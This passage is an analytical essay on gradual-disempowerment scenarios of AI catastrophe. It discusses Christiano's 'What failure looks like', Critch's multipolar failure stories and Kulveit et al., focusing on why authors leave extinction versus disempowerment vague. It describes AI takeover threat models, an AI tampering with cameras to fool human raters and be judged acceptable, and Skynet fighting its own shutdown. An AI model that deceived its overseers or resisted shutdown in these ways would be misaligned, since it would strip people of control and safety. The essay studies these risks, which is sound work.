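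Kulveit and colleagues accepted this. In another reply, they described their paper as mainly about what a sustained period of technological unemployment would do to civilization if nobody made breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. They said an argument that things would move faster "would be a good objection". AI has advanced quickly up to 2026, and if that continues, a long period in which machines do most of the work but can't yet transform the world looks less likely.

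Fast AI progress could also prevent a gradual loss of control from starting. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano assumed that companies, ministries and armies would already be using AI widely when things went wrong. He thought this became less likely the faster AI improved, and that with a fast enough takeoff the same failures would happen inside a single AI laboratory. This depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly institutions adopt it. A police force may take ten years to replace its computer systems. If AI far beyond human ability arrives in three, people will still be running the police.

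Speed also affects the possible endings differently. Christiano remarked in his talk that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would quickly go from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold increase would take ten years. At the same pace, a whole economy would grow 10,000-fold in a little over 13 years, compared with about 310 years at 3 per cent a year. Shortages of land and energy that look centuries away could therefore arrive within a working life.

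Human generations can't be sped up in the same way. Even at one child per woman, extinction would take about six centuries. The machine economy would reach whatever limits land, energy and heat impose on it long before then, so humanity could die out through falling births only if it first survived that growth.

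## Why do the authors leave the ending vague?

Critch says that everyone dies, but most of the other authors either don't say who survives or give more than one answer. Christiano has explained his reasons for being vague most fully, in the 2019 comments under *What failure looks like*, after Shulman complained there that the wording gave readers a false picture of how the story ends.

### What Christiano said about his wording

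Shulman thought the post "systematically misleads readers" into believing that its scenario has no robot army seizing the world. He cited a Vox article, whose writer said that Christiano's first scenario "doesn't precisely envision human extinction" and was about human irrelevance. Shulman instead took Christiano to mean that AI systems would control every army that mattered, take what people owned and perhaps kill them, and that people couldn't stop this even if they all fought together.

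The word "influence" caused part of the confusion. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence, and Vox took this to mean influence over other people, like that of a startup founder who needs to win over investors. For Christiano, controlling the military was a central example of influence. He admitted that the word probably gave people the wrong idea and said he should change it. He still preferred it to "power", because people who hear "power" tend to start arguing about what power is.

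Christiano agreed that there had been "a miscommunication about the end state", and that his phrase for the result of Part II, "lots of obvious destruction", was an understatement. In the same exchange, he called the last sentence of Part I, about spreading through the stars, the "worst offender". But he thought Vox had been more accurate about Part I than about Part II. Its remark about extinction fairly describes Part I as he wrote it. Vox's readers couldn't have known that he expected AI to take over soon afterwards, because he had left that out.

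Even after this, Christiano didn't want to put a robot army at the centre of the story. He expected people to lose control before an army could defeat a united humanity, because humanity isn't united and there are easier ways to fail than by losing a war. Readers who pictured a war might conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem, but he thought they would only delay it. Shulman accepted that AI systems might win in other ways, but in each case they would end up controlling the means of force, and he thought saying so would help people understand the outcome. He suggested that Christiano had focused so much on how the world gets onto a bad path that he had been unclear about where it leads.

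### Three reasons for stopping early

Christiano gave three reasons for focusing on the period before the end. The first was that people can still do something then. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late, and he thought a sensible person would blame the earlier moment when things got out of control.

His second reason was that imagining killer robots makes alignment look too easy. People who imagine them tend to ask how to give an AI a goal that will stop it from killing everyone. Christiano thought engineers could probably do that by training an AI to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, since nobody would approve a video of a massacre. But the AI could still do terrible harm to society through changes too complicated for anyone to judge from a video. Christiano considered this solution totally inadequate, though it would satisfy someone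 who worried only about massacres.

Third, he wanted a picture that would be roughly accurate whatever readers thought about the singularity. He told another commenter that he wanted people to be able to separate objections to the idea that there is any risk from objections to things that make it worse, such as very fast progress or a war. A reader who expects AI to improve slowly for decades could accept most of Part I, but would probably stop reading at a robot takeover in 2049.

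Shulman challenged the point about videos, noting that Christiano himself had written about an AI that tampers with the camera so that the video looks fine whatever happens in front of it. Christiano replied that he had been describing what an AI would do if nobody solved the problem, and that he thought people most likely would solve it. Even if they failed, he expected that they would typically have learned enough to prevent the most obvious disasters, including killings, "at least for a long subjective time". He said an AI that was learning to tamper with cameras would usually leave hints, which a weaker AI could spot and penalize. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

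"Subjective" is an important qualification. He seems to have meant a long time for fast machines, which could be short by the calendar.

Another of his remarks may explain the mild tone of Part I better than any of his three reasons, though he didn't offer it as a reason. To someone who expects things to go well overall, the most realistic failures seem to be near misses, while someone who expects things to go badly will find total failure more realistic. So an author who thinks people will probably solve alignment will tend to write about a society that almost solved it, and such a society has already dealt with the most obvious ways for AI to kill people.

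Christiano has since talked openly about deaths, but readers can still misunderstand what he means by gradual. When Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported his 2023 podcast estimate, it contrasted him with Yudkowsky and said he expected the end to come "more gradually", though he had described a transition of about a year.

### Critch names the ending and leaves the route open

In November 2020, Critch published a post on why researchers should study many AI systems and many groups of people together. He wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* partly to supply concrete extinction scenarios, which the earlier post lacked. In the later post, he asks readers to look for robust agent-agnostic processes instead of being "super focused" on how fast the technology develops. He argues that someone who has found the pressure driving such a process can predict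 some features of the future without knowing how they will come about. Similarly, you can know that water poured on a hillside will end up in the valley without knowing which stones it will run around.

This is a good reason to leave out the details, but it supports some predictions better than others. Critch's example, that machines will tend to replace people, follows quite directly from competition to produce more cheaply. That competition alone isn't enough to support the further prediction that everyone will die. His closing list of what runs out begins with "e.g." and ends with an ellipsis, which suggests that he meant farmland, water and oxygen as illustrations, though he doesn't say so.

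In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, published four years later, Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman argued for being explicit. They wrote that when scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction, many people ask "But how?" They thought people would need to know that others also found stories of extinction plausible before they could act together to prevent it. Someone who privately believes such a story may keep quiet in a meeting because it sounds fantastical.

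Their gradual story has more steps between automation and death than the production web does. Robots become good company, and people begin to argue that they deserve rights. Some countries let robots earn money, vote and stand for office. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce in unionised fleets, and they soon outnumber people as both customers and voters. Solar panels then bring in more money than crops, so they replace the fields in one region after another. People protest, but they are a small minority with no money, and the robots kill those who turn violent. Most of the remaining people die of hunger or pollution within a few years of farming being abandoned worldwide.

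That explains how people lose their food much better than the 2021 post did. But "most" still leaves survivors, and Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so even this story stops slightly short of extinction. They also deliberately left out extinction through falling births because they wanted to write about people being killed, which is more abrupt and so may be more urgent to prevent. They apologised in case leaving it out was a "conceptual or moral failing".

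### Four kinds of open ending

Kulveit and his co-authors have not explained why they say so little about extinction, so their reasons can only be inferred from their paper. Most likely, they didn't need to say more because they already count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would make the catastrophe worse, but their thesis doesn't depend on it.

An ending can therefore be vague for at least four reasons:

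- Limited scope. The author tells only the part of the story that serves the purpose at hand, as Christiano did by stopping Part I before the takeover.
- A definition that makes the answer unnecessary. Kulveit and his co-authors can call the outcome an existential catastrophe without knowing whether anyone survives, and so can Kasirzadeh.
- Real uncertainty. Christiano's 2021 story and Duvenaud's interviews are examples, since neither man was sure whether people would survive.
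- Persuasive effect. The author has a view about the ending but leaves it out because of how readers would react, as Christiano did when he worried that killer robots would make the problem look easy.

Authors can have several of these reasons at once. Kulveit and his co-authors also seem unsure how the story would end, since they warn of harms that people can't "easily conceptualize" in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki examine how harm could spread and how safeguards could fail, but for safety they give no methods for causing mass death. A working description of the last step of an extinction might help somebody carry it out.

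The reason for the vagueness affects what a reader can fairly ask for. An author who is uncertain can't name the ending without pretending to know it. An author who left it out to limit the scope, or because of its effect on readers, may have an answer and could give it. Christiano gave his in the comments as soon as Shulman pressed him, but people who learned about his story from Vox would have had little reason to look there.

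### The case for leaving it open

The best argument for leaving the ending open is that every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a detailed story can't be more likely than a vaguer version of it. Christiano wrote in the 2019 post that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely".

With invented numbers, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI. If it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies. If everyone dies, there is a 25 per cent chance that the main cause is a loss of farmland, and a 50 per cent chance that this happens before 2050. Then:

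| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity permanently loses control | 30% |
| ... and everyone dies | 12% |
| ... mainly through loss of farmland | 3% |
| ... before 2050 | 1.5% |

An author who publishes only the most detailed version tells a story with a 1.5 per cent chance of coming true, when the chance of extinction is 12 per cent. Proving that the farmland can't run out would remove at most 3 of the 12 percentage points, since humanity might still die out in another way in some of those cases. A critic who saw only the detailed version might take such a proof to mean that the danger had gone.

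Vivid details can also distract readers from other dangers. One commenter on Christiano's post worried that readers might fixate on a single story and come to think it was the main or only thing to fear from AI. The commenter's other possibilities included AI-driven propaganda that makes everybody effectively insane, and groups of people who settle different parts of space with the help of their AI systems, some of whom build "utopias" that are terrible to live in. Another commenter imagined people agreeing to a voluntary "euthanasia" that they might not fully understand. Readers watching for robot armies would be poorly prepared for any of these.

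Christiano doesn't seem to have lost readers by leaving out the details. One later reviewer agreed that *What failure looks like* gave few concrete details, but found even its abstract stories much more compelling than the usual descriptions of the future.

The argument from probability works only if the author really is making the weaker claim, though. If readers are meant to conclude that everyone will probably die, all the steps that lead to those deaths still have to happen, whether or not anyone has written them down. A story in which people starve depends on nobody reopening the farms, even if it never mentions farms. That is why Jedlička can object, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the gradual stories are less plausible because their authors specify too little. The details he finds missing are about how society would respond, and a story in which nobody resists successfully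 depends on assumptions about that response even if the author never states them.

The argument also gives authors no reason to withhold how likely they think each ending is. Someone can decline to guess whether hunger, war or pollution would kill people and still estimate how many would die. Christiano did this with his 2023 probabilities, which he gave without describing how it would happen. His figures were rough, but they gave readers a clearer idea of what he expected than the last sentence of Part I had.

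### Misreading

Vox's article was an early case of an open ending misleading readers, and journalists still face the same difficulty. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience as "an existential danger to humanity". Its main example is an invented company, Hammer Co., whose owner likes the staff but has to replace them with robots because a competitor has done so. Its interviewees talk about workers losing their skills and governments no longer needing citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

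Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to include outcomes that leave everyone alive. But most people who see the words "doom" and "existential" probably assume that everyone dies, and then have to work out how a hammer factory could lead to that. Some will conclude that the experts have shown much more than they have. Others will decide that the idea is exaggerated, because losing a trade is sad but far from catastrophic. Some people who follow the subject closely misread such stories too. A February 2024 post on the forum LessWrong was titled *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)*.

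Not everyone shares Christiano's worry about killer robots. *The case for Terminator analogies*, a Slow Boring newsletter article, argues that the *Terminator* films are powerful tools for explaining the danger. In the second film, the people in charge of an AI called Skynet are frightened by how fast it learns and try to shut it down. Skynet fights back because it can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists. This is close to a serious argument about AI, and millions of people already know the plot.

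The films may suit some audiences better than others. An engineer who takes *Terminator* as a guide might try to build an AI that never shoots anyone and think that was enough, which is the mistake Christiano feared. A voter doesn't have to design anything, and may mainly need to know that AI systems could end up with the weapons. Both sides rely on their impressions of how readers react, and nobody in this debate has compared what people understand after hearing the two kinds of story.

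### Claims that are hard to test

An open ending also makes a prediction harder to check. A prediction that people will end up dead or powerless would be right if everyone is dead in 2080, or if people are living comfortably without power. It would be wrong if people kept their power. But knowing whether it was right wouldn't help anyone decide between Critch, who thinks powerless people die out, and someone who thinks they could live on for thousands of years.

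Kulveit and his co-authors suggest ways to measure disempowerment as it happens. Economists could track AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could record how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch is made by humans. They could also track how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. The authors admit that this is difficult, partly because there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole economy or culture serves people.

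These measures would help show whether people were losing influence, but they would reveal much less about whether people were going to die, since none of them covers access to food, water or land. That would require tracking other things, such as whether ordinary incomes were keeping up with the price of necessities, how much farmland people still owned, and whether they could run the farms and waterworks if the machines stopped. Critch's forecast would look much weaker if all these figures held steady for decades after people had lost nearly all their influence, and much stronger if they fell together.

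Dates make a story easier to test, but they may not help test its ending. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, until they make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures on the streets of big cities. Anyone will be able to check that, but whether the robots arrive on time doesn't settle whether people eventually starve. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest.

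### What people alive today stand to lose

For someone who measures a catastrophe by the future humanity loses, it may not matter much whether the people alive at the time survive. One commenter on Christiano's post considered a future in which AI systems expect to gain most of the universe anyway, and so don't take what people have left. The commenter called this "almost as bad" as a violent collapse in terms of astronomical waste, the value lost if humanity never uses the resources of space.

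A mother of two small children would see a very large difference between extinction and disempowerment, because her children grow up only in the second future. She might care about the far future as well, but she would probably ask first whether her children will live, and an author who writes "dead or disempowered" doesn't say.

She might also respond differently to each danger. If she expected her family to go hungry, she could campaign for protected farmland, or for an income that rises with the price of food. If she expected them to be comfortable but powerless, she might care more about keeping people in charge of courts, armies and elections.

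Some people who build AI already treat human disempowerment and extinction as alternatives. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at one of the big AI companies who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but that it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. According to Teslo, many people in San Francisco see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available.

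Whether that bargain is reasonable depends on whether people can live well for a very long time without power, which the gradual stories leave open. If they can, someone frightened enough of extinction might sensibly accept it. But if Critch is right that people need some power over machines to stay alive, they would give up their power and still die out later.
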